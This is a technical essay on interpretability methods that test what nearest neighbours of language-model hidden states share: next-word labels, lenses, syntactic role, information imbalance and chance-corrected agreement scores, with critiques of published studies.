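A decoder's prediction can differ from the word that follows in the text, so there are two possible labels for the next word. Together with the previous word, that gives three labels to keep apart:

| Label | Where it comes from | What high agreement means in a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Previous word | The text | States retain recent context |
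| Actual next word | The text | Contexts with similar continuations have similar states |
| Predicted next word | The model's most probable word at the last layer | States that lead to the same output are close together |

The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the states of earlier layers to produce a guess at every layer. In one example, the input to GPT-2 was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. At the token "175" in "model with 175", the previous word is "with", the actual next word is "billion" and the model's final guess is a comma, so all three differ. An earlier layer's guess was "million".

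That earlier guess is a poor label for a neighbour test because it changes from layer to layer. A change in the score could then come from either the labels or the states. The final guess stays the same, so an analyst can use it to score every layer.

The predicted next word needs its own chance level, which is often higher than the one for the actual next word. Suppose that after every occurrence of some word, the model gives "the" a probability of 10% and divides the rest among thousands of rare words. The predicted word is then always "the", so agreement between neighbours and chance agreement are both 100%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, chance agreement on the actual next word is only about 1%. Comparing the full probability distributions of neighbouring states avoids this problem.

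High agreement on the predicted word is unsurprising at the last layer, because the model computes its prediction directly from that state. Mudarisov and colleagues similarly found that final states with the same top prediction are closer together. The layer at which agreement starts to rise is more informative.

When the model's guess is correct, the predicted and actual next words are the same, so only its errors can separate the two labels. If the model is right 40% of the time, the analyst should score the other 60% of occurrences separately. If neighbours among these errors have high agreement on the predicted word but near-chance agreement on the actual word, that would show that the states are grouped by the model's output, including its mistakes. In the example, the state for "175" would be close to other states from which the model predicts a comma. If agreement on the actual word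 is also above chance, the states contain information about the continuation that the top guess doesn't show. For instance, "billion" might have been the model's second choice.

### Fixed phrases

Some words almost determine their neighbours. "According" nearly always comes before "to", so in a pool that contains only "according", right-word agreement and chance agreement are both close to 100% and the test is uninformative.

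A pool that mixes different words is worse, because hidden states grouped purely by word type would score far above chance. The nearest neighbours of "according", for example, would be other occurrences of "according" followed by "to". Even with a separate pool for each word, it helps to leave out words that have the same neighbouring word in more than, say, half of their occurrences.

Longer phrases can confound the test even when it compares only occurrences of the same word. For example, when "other" follows "on the", the next word is often "hand". If the states were grouped only by the preceding words, many neighbours would also share "hand" as the next word, even if the model had not formed any prediction.

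To control for this, an analyst can search for each state's neighbours only among occurrences with a different left word, then recompute the chance level from those candidates. For example, "on the other hand" and "in her other hand" have different words before "other" but the same word after it. If the two states at "other" get closer in the higher layers, the shared next word is a more likely explanation than the left word. Requiring the preceding two or three words to differ makes the test stricter but leaves fewer candidates.

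Fixed phrases probably don't explain the rise in right-word agreement that Voita and colleagues found in the LM. If each word had its own pool, a word like "according" would add roughly the same amount of agreement at every layer. If the pools mixed different words, the LM's decline in token identity should have lowered right-word agreement. Grouping by the left word can't easily explain the rise either, because left-word agreement fell at the same time.

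The fall in left-word agreement is less secure. The paper doesn't make clear whether each word had its own pool in this test. If different words shared a pool, a decline in token-identity agreement could by itself lower left-word agreement.

### When the next word becomes readable

Measurements on newer decoders give a more detailed picture of where the next word appears, although they don't count neighbours. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer $\ell$ they trained a lens that adjusts the state $h_\ell$ before applying the model's output step:

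$$\tilde{h}_\ell=(I+A_\ell)\,h_\ell+b_\ell$$

Training fits the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. When both are zero, the lens is the logit lens. Lombardo and colleagues trained on 226 million tokens and measured on 16 million others.

They then found the directions in which each $A_\ell$ makes its strongest corrections and compared them between adjacent layers. The similarity rises, stays nearly level and then falls, and they used these changes to divide each model into three phases. The table gives the average share of layers in each phase and how often each lens ranks the final token first.

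| Phase | Share of layers | Trained lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Rises from about 20% to 35% | About 1% |
| 2 | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| 3 | 21% | Continues to rise | 30–50% |

At the first layer, the final token was among the trained lens's top five about twice as often as it was ranked first. In the third phase, this ratio fell to 1.2–1.5. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the early layers produce several candidates, the middle layers narrow these to one, and the last layers convert it into a form that the output step can use. In deeper models, the middle phase is longer while the other two hardly grow. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation rests on correlations, since they did not intervene in the models' computations.

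The logit lens results also differ from those in *interpreting GPT*, where GPT-2's final guess usually ranked high by the middle layers. So the layer where a prediction seems to form depends on both the model and the method used to read the prediction.

The third phase looks the most promising for a neighbour test. The additions to the states in that phase are up to ten times as long as before and mostly lie in fewer directions, so they could change distances a lot. Agreement on the predicted word might then rise most in the last fifth of the layers, even though a trained lens can partly decode that word from the start. This is a guess, because a direction that helps a lens may contribute little to the distances between states.

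One weakness of the early lens results is that a lens can learn common word pairs. If the first-layer state identifies the current word, the lens can guess "to" after "according" and "the" after "of" without using any context. Comparing the lens with a table of the most likely word after each token would show how much context adds. The size of the early effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives the first-layer figure as about 20% in its introduction but 28–33% in its results section.

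Second, the paper doesn't specify whether "final token" means the token the model predicts or the token that actually comes next. The logit lens's score at the last layer would settle this, because the lens's output there is the model's own output. The score would be 100% if "final token" means the predicted token, and would equal the model's accuracy if it means the actual next token.

### Neighbour lists and prediction loss

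Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, compared neighbour lists but did not label the neighbours. They ran Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens and searched for each token's neighbours within its own passage. They then measured how much each token's neighbour lists overlapped between adjacent layers at $k=2$. Results were similar for values of $k$ from 1 to 6.

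They also shuffled the tokens of each passage, which keeps the same words but changes their order. Around layer 10 of Llama 3 8B, neighbour lists changed more from one layer to the next in shuffled text than in normal text. At other layers, they changed about as much in both. Word order therefore affects which tokens stay close together in the early to middle layers, but this test doesn't show whether the left word, the next word or the wider context is responsible.

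Part of the difference may also come from near-ties in distance between neighbours. Shuffled text had a higher intrinsic dimension around the same layers. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated dimension from the ratio of the distances to a token's second and first neighbours, and a higher dimension means a ratio closer to 1. At dimension 10, the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away than the first, and at dimension 20 only about 5%. With smaller gaps, a slight movement can more easily change the neighbour list.

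For one passage, they also split the text into blocks of 256, 64, 16 or 4 tokens and rearranged the blocks. With blocks of four, three-quarters of the tokens keep the same word to their left but lose most of the wider context. Comparing the four-token version with a full shuffle over many passages would show how much the immediate neighbours matter.

They also compared intrinsic dimension with prediction loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Passages with higher loss had higher intrinsic dimension in all three models, most clearly around the layers where dimension peaks.

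To explain this, Viswanathan and colleagues used entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty from its predicted probabilities alone. In Llama 3 8B, a passage's average entropy was close to its average loss. Separating the effect of the predicted next word from that of the actual one therefore requires labels for individual tokens rather than averages over passages.

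## Testing for syntactic role

The test for syntactic role counts how often a state's nearest neighbours share its grammatical label. The result depends on the type of label used. Part of speech is the coarsest, while CCG supertags and phrase structure capture more of how a word fits into its sentence.

### Part of speech, supertag and smallest phrase

The Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed newspaper sentences, has about 50 part-of-speech tags. Such tags group "smile", "build" and "seem" together as verbs, but "smile" needs only a subject, "build" also needs an object, and "seem" needs another verb phrase, as in "they seem to smile".

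Supertags make these distinctions. Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) builds them from a few basic categories, such as $S$ for sentence, $N$ for noun and $NP$ for noun phrase, and two slashes. A word labelled $X/Y$ combines with a $Y$ on its right to form an $X$, and a word labelled $X\backslash Y$ combines with a $Y$ on its left. In *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017), "smile" has the supertag $S\backslash NP$, "build" has $(S\backslash NP)/NP$ and "seem" has $(S\backslash NP)/(S\backslash NP)$.

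In "they build boats", the verb first combines with "boats" on its right, which cancels the last $NP$ and leaves $S\backslash NP$. This then combines with "they" on its left to give $S$, a complete sentence. Once every word has its supertag, only a few parses are possible.

*Something Old, Something New* (Clark, 2021) uses a grammar with around 1,300 supertags. One example contains the words "inspired by a carving in the cornice", where both prepositions have the same part-of-speech tag but different supertags, because "by" modifies a verb phrase and "in" modifies a noun phrase.

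Ghader and Monz used a third label, the smallest phrase that contains the word. They replaced the phrase's words with placeholders so that only its tree structure counted. The table applies all three labels to Clark's example, leaving out the marks that CCG adds to $S$ for features such as the passive.

| Word | Part of speech | CCG supertag | Smallest phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| by | preposition | $((S\backslash NP)\backslash(S\backslash NP))/NP$ | by a carving in the cornice |
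| a | determiner | $NP/N$ | a carving |
| carving | noun | $N$ | a carving |
| in | preposition | $(NP\backslash NP)/NP$ | in the cornice |
| the | determiner | $NP/N$ | the cornice |
| cornice | noun | $N$ | the cornice |

If "a" and "carving" were nearest neighbours, they would match perfectly in phrase structure but not in part of speech or supertag. "By" and "in" would match only in part of speech.

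If all 1,300 supertags were equally frequent, chance agreement would be about 0.08%. It is higher in practice because supertag frequencies follow a power law, according to *Supertagging the Long Tail with Tree-Structured Decoding of Complex Categories* (2020), so a few common supertags cover much of any text. If the second most common were half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, chance agreement would be about 2.7%. In a pool that contains only one word, chance agreement is usually much higher, and for "the", which nearly always has the supertag $NP/N$, it is close to 100%.

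The long tail also causes labelling errors. Earlier taggers ignored any supertag with fewer than 10 examples in their training data, so they had to give rare constructions a more common label. The taggers that Clark lists were 91.5% to 96.2% accurate on newspaper text. If their errors were independent, both words of a matching pair would get the right label 84% to 93% of the time.

### Neighbours in recurrent and transformer encoders

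Ghader and Monz compared two kinds of translation encoder, a recurrent network and a six-layer transformer. The recurrent network had two layers that read the sentence forwards and two that read it backwards, and they joined the outputs for each word into a 1,024-dimensional vector. They took 512-dimensional states from the transformer's top layer. They trained both kinds for English-German and German-English, set aside 100,000 random sentence pairs, and found each word occurrence's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.

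They then counted how many of the ten neighbours were also neighbours of the word's embedding. They also counted how many were directly linked to the word in WordNet, a dictionary database (or GermaNet, its German counterpart), as synonyms, antonyms, or more general or more specific terms. For syntax, they compared the smallest phrase containing the word with the smallest phrase containing each neighbour.

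| Measure | English, recurrent | English, transformer | German, recurrent | German, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours shared with the embedding | 18% | 37% | 24% | 33% |
| Direct relatives in the dictionary | 24% | 67% | 51% | 74% |
| Phrase-structure precision | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of tags inside the phrases | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Ghader and Monz conclude that transformers capture word meaning better and recurrent networks capture syntactic similarity better. Large differences in overlap with embedding neighbours support the claim about word meaning. For English nouns, the overlap was 14% in the recurrent encoder and 38% in the transformer. Adverbs were an exception, with slightly more overlap in the recurrent encoder (36%) than in the transformer (33%). The paper treats the 18% overlap as the share of a state's information that the embedding already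 contains, but overlap between neighbour lists doesn't measure that share.

The dictionary result may partly reflect token identity. A WordNet synonym set includes the word itself, and the paper doesn't make clear whether another occurrence of the same word counted as a relative. If it did, some of the 67% are repetitions of the same word. That would help explain how two-thirds of a word's neighbours could be direct relatives when many words have few relatives.

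The phrase comparison used PARSEVAL, a standard score for parsers. Precision is the share of phrases in the neighbour's tree that also occur in the original word's tree, and recall is the share of phrases in the original word's tree that also occur in the neighbour's. PARSEVAL normally compares two parses of the same sentence, so a phrase matches if it has the same label and covers the same words. Neighbours usually come from different sentences, and the paper doesn't explain how phrases of different lengths were aligned.

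The way phrases are aligned can change the score a lot. In Clark's example, the smallest phrase containing "by" has five phrases, counting itself, and the smallest phrase containing "in" has two. If only the labels must match, both phrases for "in" have a match and precision is 100%. If phrases must also cover the same word positions, only the noun phrase at the second and third words matches, and precision is 50%.

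### What the missing chance level changes

Ghader and Monz give no chance level for any of these scores. This hardly matters for the embedding and dictionary comparisons, because ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of thousands would almost never include any of the right ones.

However, random words often have similar phrases because short noun phrases are so common. The published scores are consistent with either a low or a high chance level. If random pairs scored 0.10, both English encoders would be far above chance. If random pairs scored 0.30, the recurrent encoder would be 0.08 above chance and the transformer only 0.01, so grammar would have almost no influence on the transformer's neighbours.

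If both encoders had the same chance level, correcting for it would not change which one scores higher. But their chance levels might differ, because their neighbour lists can contain different words. For example, if verbs were more common in the transformer's lists, its chance level could be lower, since verb phrases tend to be long and varied. Shuffling the phrase labels among each encoder's neighbours would give its correct chance level.

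In German, the gap is too small to support the conclusion. Because of rounding, the true difference between 0.12 and 0.11 could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.02, and the paper gives no margin of error. The English gap is more convincing, but it comes from one trained model of each kind and only from the transformer's top layer. Osman and colleagues plotted the chance level alongside their token identity scores, which makes this kind of judgement much easier.

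### Sentence position and reading direction

Ghader and Monz also tracked the first two scores, overlap with embedding neighbours and overlap with dictionary relatives, along the sentence. In the recurrent encoder, both scores rose until about the fifth position and then fell, whereas neither fell in the transformer. Both encoders processed the same sentences, so a change in vocabulary along the sentence is unlikely to explain the difference. Ghader and Monz attribute the decline to recurrence. The recurrent encoder's neighbours were also closer together near both ends of a sentence. The paper calls its measure of this closeness a variance, but the formula is an average squared cosine distance.

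Separating the recurrent network's two directions gave a clearer result:

| Layer | Neighbours shared with the embedding | Direct relatives in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 12% | 18% |
| Backward | 24% | 29% |

The forward layer's overlap with the embedding fell as the layer read more of the sentence. The backward layer, which reads from the end, had an almost constant overlap except at the very beginning of the sentence. If the amount of text read were the only cause, its overlap should have fallen towards the beginning.

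Ghader and Monz conclude that the backward layer captures more word meaning and the forward layer more context. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Ghader and Monz did not compare phrase structure separately for the two directions, so it is unknown whether the forward layer's neighbours share grammar, preceding words or position.

### Supertags in the LM, MLM and MT models

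Voita and colleagues tested supertags on the same sample of 100 word types they used to test neighbouring words. In the MLM, agreement decreases in the upper layers. They relate this to a 2019 study by Tenney and colleagues, which found that layers contribute more to grammatical tasks up to a certain depth and less near the top.

Token identity is unlikely to explain the fall in supertag agreement. Occurrences of the same word often share a supertag, so the recovery of token identity near the top of the MLM should have raised agreement if different words shared a candidate pool. The fall probably reflects a real decline in how much syntactic context influences distances.

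Voita and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot occurrences of "is", coloured by supertag. The companion page, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, describes the supertag groups as preserved in the upper layers of the MT encoder and slightly lost in the MLM. This fits the training objectives, since translating "is" requires identifying whether it introduces an adjective, a noun phrase or a passive verb. As before, the evidence consists of curves without numerical values and one example word.

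The whole supertag is a poor label for the LM because part of it describes words the model has not yet processed. Voita and colleagues therefore scored the left and right parts separately. In the supertag for "build", $(S\backslash NP)/NP$, the left part describes the subject and the right part describes the object. In the LM, agreement on the left part rises and then falls, while agreement on the right part grows.

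The initial rise contrasts with agreement on the previous word, which falls with depth in the same model. The previous word's identity is available as soon as attention copies it, but its grammatical relation to the current word may take several layers to compute. The LM could therefore lose the exact word while still gaining information about the syntax.

Agreement on the right part has a ceiling, as agreement on the next word does, because the model can only predict them. The ceiling should be higher for the right part, though, because a word can have the same supertag before different next words, as "is" does in "is tired" and "is cold".

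Comparing left parts is less informative for verbs, because most English verbs have a subject on their left and so their left parts often match by chance. It is more informative for words such as prepositions, which can attach to a noun phrase or a verb phrase. The paper doesn't break down the results by word or explain how it splits nested supertags such as the one for "by", whose left argument is itself a category with a left argument.

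A study of a decoder model could also label each state with the grammatical class of the predicted next word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied a trained lens to Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B and recorded the layer at which the model's final prediction first ranked top. Predicted determiners first ranked top around layer 5 on average, and predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. If neighbours follow the same pattern, states that lead to "the" would come together at much earlier layers than states that lead to a particular noun. A test that labelled only the current word could miss this grouping, because it would depend on the class of the next word.

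### Grammatical function in ELMo

Words can also be compared by grammatical function, such as subject or object. In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) took 400,000 occurrences of content words from Wikipedia and found the nearest neighbour of each by cosine similarity. In ELMo, 58.0% of these neighbours had the same function, but 73.6% were the same word, and this repetition often accounts for the shared function.

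To bring out the grammar, they generated groups of sentences with the same structure but different words. BERT replaced the content words one at a time, so that "a train ticket is purchased" became "a travel document is acquired". They then trained a linear map, which reduces each vector from 2,048 numbers to 75, to bring together words with corresponding places in these sentences. Afterwards, 69.9% of nearest neighbours had the same grammatical function as the original word, and only 28.4% were the same word.

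ELMo's states therefore contained information about grammatical function that distances between the original vectors only partly reflected. A map trained in the same way on an untrained ELMo reached 46.1%, so the map's training procedure alone can't explain the improvement. Ravfogel and colleagues give no chance level for function, which makes the original 58.0% hard to interpret, but the comparison before and after the map doesn't require one.

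### Information imbalance

Vallisa and colleagues studied grammar by measuring how much neighbourhoods change between layers. They used information imbalance, which *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues, 2021) introduced to compare any two distance measures on the same data. They found each token's nearest neighbour at one layer and measured how near that neighbour was at another.

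Let $j^A(i)$ be the nearest neighbour of token $i$ at layer $A$, and let $r^B(i,j)$ be the rank of token $j$ at layer $B$, where the token closest to $i$ has rank 1. For the set $S_p$ of tokens with part of speech $p$ in a text of $N$ tokens, the imbalance is

$$\Delta_p(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{|S_p|}\sum_{i\in S_p} r^B\big(i,j^A(i)\big)$$

The table illustrates the calculation with the five tokens of "the dog chased a cat". It shows where each token lies at a first layer and at a later one, its nearest neighbour at the later layer, and that neighbour's rank at the first layer.

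| Token | First layer | Later layer | Nearest, later layer | Its rank, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | dog | 3 |
| dog | (8, 0) | (3, 0) | cat | 1 |
| chased | (6, 0) | (3, −3) | dog | 1 |
| a | (1, 0) | (9, 0) | cat | 4 |
| cat | (9, 0) | (5, 0) | dog | 1 |

At the first layer, the tokens nearest to "the" are "a", "chased" and "dog", in that order, so "dog" has rank 3. The five ranks average 2, and multiplying this by 2/5 gives an imbalance of 0.8 from the later layer to the first. The imbalance is 1.4 for the two determiners alone, whose ranks average 3.5, and 0.4 for the nouns and the verb.

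The lowest possible value is also 0.4, because no rank can be below 1. Each token has four possible neighbours, so a random one has an average rank of 2.5, which gives an imbalance of 1. The highest possible value is 1.6, when each token's nearest neighbour at one layer is its furthest at the other. For a text of 1,218 tokens, the average length in the study, the lowest possible value is 0.0016, and random neighbours still give 1.

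Reversing the direction, by finding nearest neighbours at the first layer and looking up their ranks at the later layer, gives 0.88 instead of 0.8. The asymmetry is larger when one space contains information that the other lacks. In simulated data, Glielmo and colleagues compared distances in a plane with distances along one of its axes. Distances in the plane predicted neighbours on the axis much better than the reverse, because points close together in the plane are also close along the axis, but points close along the axis can be far apart in the plane.

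Unlike neighbour agreement, information imbalance ignores the neighbours' labels. If the nearest neighbour of "the" changed from one determiner to another that had been far away, imbalance would be high, but agreement in part of speech would stay at 100%. If it changed instead to a noun that had ranked second, imbalance would barely rise, but agreement would drop to zero. The measure can therefore show when neighbours change and for which words, but not how often neighbours share a part of speech.

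### Function words and content words

Vallisa and colleagues applied the measure to their 539 English documents in two encoders, ModernBERT and bigbird-roberta-large, and two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They compared function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions) with content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and treated proper nouns separately.

They also measured intrinsic dimension by counting neighbours in a large and a small ball around each state. If halving the radius leaves a quarter of the neighbours, the dimension is 2, and if it leaves an eighth, the dimension is 3.

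The paper claims that the dimension for function words generally expands earlier and collapses sooner than for content words, but the pattern varies between models. In ModernBERT, function words reach a broad plateau before content words peak. In Gemma, function words peak at layer 6, but so do verbs and adverbs. In bigbird-roberta-large, the dimension for determiners and pronouns decreases over the first half of the model, then peaks at layer 13 with the other classes. Vallisa and colleagues attribute this exception to the model's training.

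In the encoders, a word's neighbours in later layers best predict its first-layer neighbours when it is a function word. In the middle layers of the decoders, the prediction is worst for function words, so their neighbourhoods change more than those of other words. The neighbourhoods of proper nouns change little throughout.

Vallisa and colleagues attribute the difference to access to context. An encoder can relate "the" to its noun from the first layer, because attention works in both directions. In a decoder, they argue, the relation can form only once the model has processed the noun. But a decoder's state for "the" cannot depend on a noun that comes after it. The state of "the" could move towards those of likely nouns as the model predicts the next word, or the noun's state could move towards that of "the", since the noun can attend to it. To separate these explanations, one could keep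 the text up to "the" fixed and vary the noun. The state of "the" would stay the same, so any change in its neighbour list must come from the other tokens.

Repetition could also explain the encoder result. Suppose a document of 1,218 tokens contains "the" 60 times, and these 60 states stay closest to each other at both layers but in a random order. The nearest one at the later layer will have an average rank of 30 at the earlier layer, which gives an imbalance of only 0.05. A noun that occurs once has no copies to stay close to, so function words would look stable because they repeat. Excluding neighbours of the same word type would test this. Repetition can't explain the decoder result, where function words change most.

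In another experiment with the two encoders, Vallisa and colleagues tested what function words gain from their context. They took 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties, averaged the hidden states of either the function words or the content words in each abstract, and trained a classifier at each layer to identify the specialty. Accuracy was high from the start with content words. With function words it started much lower, then rose sharply around layer 19 and nearly caught up. In ModernBERT, this rise happened as determiners moved away from their first-layer neighbours.

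This is good evidence that function words absorb information about the topic, since "the" and "of" carry little information about medicine on their own. It is weaker evidence that they absorb it from the words they grammatically belong to, because the classifier would work just as well if attention brought it in from anywhere in the abstract.

### Recognising function words from geometry alone

Vallisa and colleagues also tested whether changes in a token's neighbourhood reveal its grammatical class. They sampled 10,000 tokens and described each one only by its local intrinsic dimension and its neighbour ranks across layers. They then trained a logistic regression on 80% of the tokens to distinguish function words from content words, tested it on the rest, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

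| Features, all four models combined | Accuracy | F1 for function words |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension and neighbour ranks | 0.878 | 0.830 |
| Dimension only | 0.850 | 0.793 |
| Neighbour ranks only | 0.830 | 0.748 |
| Shuffled features | 0.593 | 0.389 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The paper's text gives the F1 as 0.878, but its table shows that this is the accuracy.

The shuffled features are a weak baseline. The published precision and recall imply that about 37% of the test tokens were function words, so a classifier that always answered "content word" would be right 63% of the time, more often than the shuffled classifier. One that always answered "function word" would have an F1 of 0.54. The full classifier is still clearly better than both.

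Neighbour ranks are much less reliable in single models. In Gemma, they gave an accuracy of 0.603, below the 0.63 from always answering "content word", while dimension gave 0.802. In ModernBERT, neighbour ranks did slightly better than dimension, with an accuracy of 0.785 compared with 0.770. When the classifier had to choose among seven parts of speech, its accuracy with all features was 0.529.

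Vallisa and colleagues conclude that local geometry encodes grammatical role independently of word identity. The classifier did not receive the words, but a word that repeats often has many copies of itself nearby, which affects both dimension and neighbour ranks. The classifier could therefore have recognised some function words by their frequency. Comparing function and content words that occur equally often in each document would show how much of the result remains without this frequency cue.

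Using a different measure, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) found in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* that function and content words separate in early layers. For each token, they computed the cosine between its vector and those of the other tokens in the text, then tested how well these cosines predicted the other vectors' lengths. They ran this on 100 paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2 and three newer decoders. In early layers, vectors that pointed in the same direction as a function word's vector tended to be short. The measure's correlation with the distinction between function and content words reached 0.8, then declined with depth.

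Liu and colleagues take this as support for the view that BERT processes syntax in its early layers and meaning in its later ones. Earlier evidence for that view came from probes, and critics objected that a probe might learn the grammar rather than detect it in the model. The new measure avoids that objection, but word frequency could again explain the result, since function words are also the most common words. The pattern also depends on vector length, so testing whether the pattern affects which states are close together requires Euclidean distance.

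## Deciding which property matters most when they overlap

Each test so far scores one property on its own, and the raw scores can't be compared directly to rank the properties. Part of speech has few values, so neighbours match on it by chance far more often than on token identity, which has thousands. The properties also overlap, because most words have one usual part of speech. Two occurrences of "table", for example, will normally match in both token identity and part of speech.

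### One pool, conflicting rankings

Suppose a pool contains 100 word types with 1,000 occurrences each, and every word has only one part of speech. There are 30 nouns, 20 verbs, 15 adjectives, 15 adverbs, 10 prepositions and 10 pronouns. At some layer, 40% of the nearest neighbours are the same word and 60% have the same part of speech.

| | Word | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.40 | 0.60 |
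| Chance level | 0.01 | 0.195 |
| Ratio to chance | 40 | 3.1 |
| Highest possible ratio | 100 | 5.1 |
| Corrected score | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Neighbours share a part of speech more often than they share a word, but word agreement is higher relative to chance. That ratio is a poor basis for ranking the two properties, because for part of speech it could not exceed 5.1 even if every neighbour matched.

The corrected score puts both properties on a scale from 0 at chance to 1 for perfect agreement. With $A$ for agreement and $C$ for chance, it is

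$$\kappa=\frac{A-C}{1-C}$$

The kappa statistics that measure agreement between human annotators have the same form. Part of speech gets the higher score, but that result is almost automatic when one property determines the other.

In this pool, same-word neighbours always match in part of speech. They make up 0.40 of all neighbours, so the other 0.20 that match must be different words. Different words make up 0.60 of all neighbours, so agreement among them is

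$$\frac{0.60-0.40}{0.60}=0.33$$

Chance among different words is (0.195 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.19, which gives a corrected score of 0.18. This is conditional agreement, the agreement in one property among neighbours that differ in another. The three corrected scores are linked by

$$1-\kappa_{\text{class}}=(1-\kappa_{\text{word}})(1-\kappa_{\text{class, different words}})$$

or 0.50 = 0.61 × 0.82. Part of speech therefore beats the word whenever different-word neighbours match in part of speech even slightly more often than chance. If they matched exactly at chance, the states would be grouped by word alone, yet agreement in part of speech would still be 0.51 and both corrected scores would be 0.39. Only the last 0.09 of the 0.60 is evidence that part of speech matters beyond the word.

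### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

The corrected score measures agreement against chance and perfection, but other reference points may suit the question better. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a similar correction for probes. It replaces chance with a floor, the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and perfection with a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

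$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

In the invented pool, 0.51 is a natural floor for part of speech because grouping by word alone would produce that score. The observed score is 0.09 above this floor, out of a possible 0.49 if the ceiling is 1. This gives a rescaled score of 0.18, which equals the corrected score among different words. With chance as the floor, the rescaled score is 0.50. The 0.18 measures what part of speech adds to word identity, while the 0.50 measures how well neighbours match in part of speech for any reason.

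The corrected score also depends on the ceiling. If tagging errors limited part-of-speech agreement to 0.90, the score would be 0.57 instead of 0.50. Garg points out that underestimating the ceiling makes a representation look better than it is.

Floors and ceilings can also change with the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on data with a different source of uncertainty. The probe's score for a quantity needed in the calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the floor had also risen from 0.01 to 0.09, and the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 78% of the available range before the change and 82% after it. The data had become less informative, while the states were about as good as before relative to that range. Neighbour scores from two text collections should likewise be compared relative to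 each collection's floor and ceiling.

### Removing the overlap

There are several ways to separate overlapping properties, and each answers a different question.

| Method | What it tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude neighbours of the same word | Whether different words of one class lie together | Related forms, such as "walk" and "walks", can still match through their meaning |
| Hold the word fixed and vary its role | Whether the uses of one word separate by role | Only words with more than one role qualify |
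| Match candidates on frequency and position | Whether the grouping goes beyond those two properties | Few candidates may remain |
| Split the variance among properties | How much each property adds to the average squared distance | Average distances don't determine the nearest neighbours |

An analyst can exclude same-word neighbours by deleting them from the existing lists, as in the calculation above, or by searching again among other words only. Deletion leaves some states with short or empty lists, so words whose occurrences lie close together contribute less to the result. A new search gives every state $k$ neighbours, but includes more distant ones. It is better for comparing layers because the same states contribute equally at each layer.

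Conditional agreement can rise while raw agreement falls. Suppose that at a higher layer of the invented model, word agreement drops to 0.10 and part-of-speech agreement to 0.45. Among neighbours that are different words, part-of-speech agreement is then (0.45 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 0.39, up from 0.33. Part of speech therefore matters more for grouping different words at this layer.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect with classifiers. Their method measures what a hidden state contributes to a prediction beyond a baseline such as the word's embedding. When they accounted for that baseline, they found that part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

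Testing the effect of syntactic role with the word held fixed requires words like "work", which can be a noun or a verb. The invented pool has no such words. The chance level has to be calculated from each word's own mix of roles. If a word is a noun in 80% of its occurrences and a verb in the rest, two random occurrences share a role with probability 0.68. This test can disagree with the different-word test. If each word's hidden state shifts in its own direction when the word changes from noun to verb, the two uses of each word will separate clearly, but nouns in general will not lie close together.

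Word frequency can make neighbours agree in part of speech even after same-word neighbours are excluded. Suppose the 20 prepositions and pronouns are very common in the model's training text and the other 80 words are rare. If different-word neighbours always came from the same frequency group but were otherwise random, a pronoun's neighbour would be another pronoun 9 times in 19. Averaged over the pool, agreement in part of speech among different words would be 0.31, close to the 0.33 in the example. Restricting each state's candidate neighbours to its own frequency group raises the chance level to the same 0.31, which leaves little of the agreement for part of speech to explain. Position needs the same control, since pronouns often come early in a sentence.

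### A space that suppresses the word

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues dealt with the overlap by changing the space, using the linear map described in the section on syntactic role. They trained the map on pairs of words from the same sentence and represented each pair by the difference between its two mapped vectors. Training brought corresponding pairs together and pushed away the most similar pair from a sentence with a different structure. That pair often contained related words.

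In one example, the nearest neighbour of "projectile" in ELMo's original space was another occurrence of "projectile". After the mapping, the nearest neighbour was "weapon", which occupied a similar place in its sentence.

The published percentages don't directly show how often neighbours that were different words shared a function, but they do set a minimum. In ELMo's mapped space, 69.9% of neighbours shared the function and 28.4% were the same word, so at least 41.5% were different words that shared the function. Different words made up 71.6% of neighbours, so at least 58% of the different-word neighbours shared the function. For BERT, the minimum is 53%. The same calculation gives no useful minimum for the original spaces, because same-word neighbours (82.9% in BERT) were common enough to account for all the matches in function.

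Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated the test on the parts of speech whose words vary most in function, where two uses of the same word are less likely to match by chance.

| Neighbours with the same function | All words | Words with varied functions |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, original | 58.0% | 50.9% |
| ELMo, mapped | 69.9% | 67.1% |
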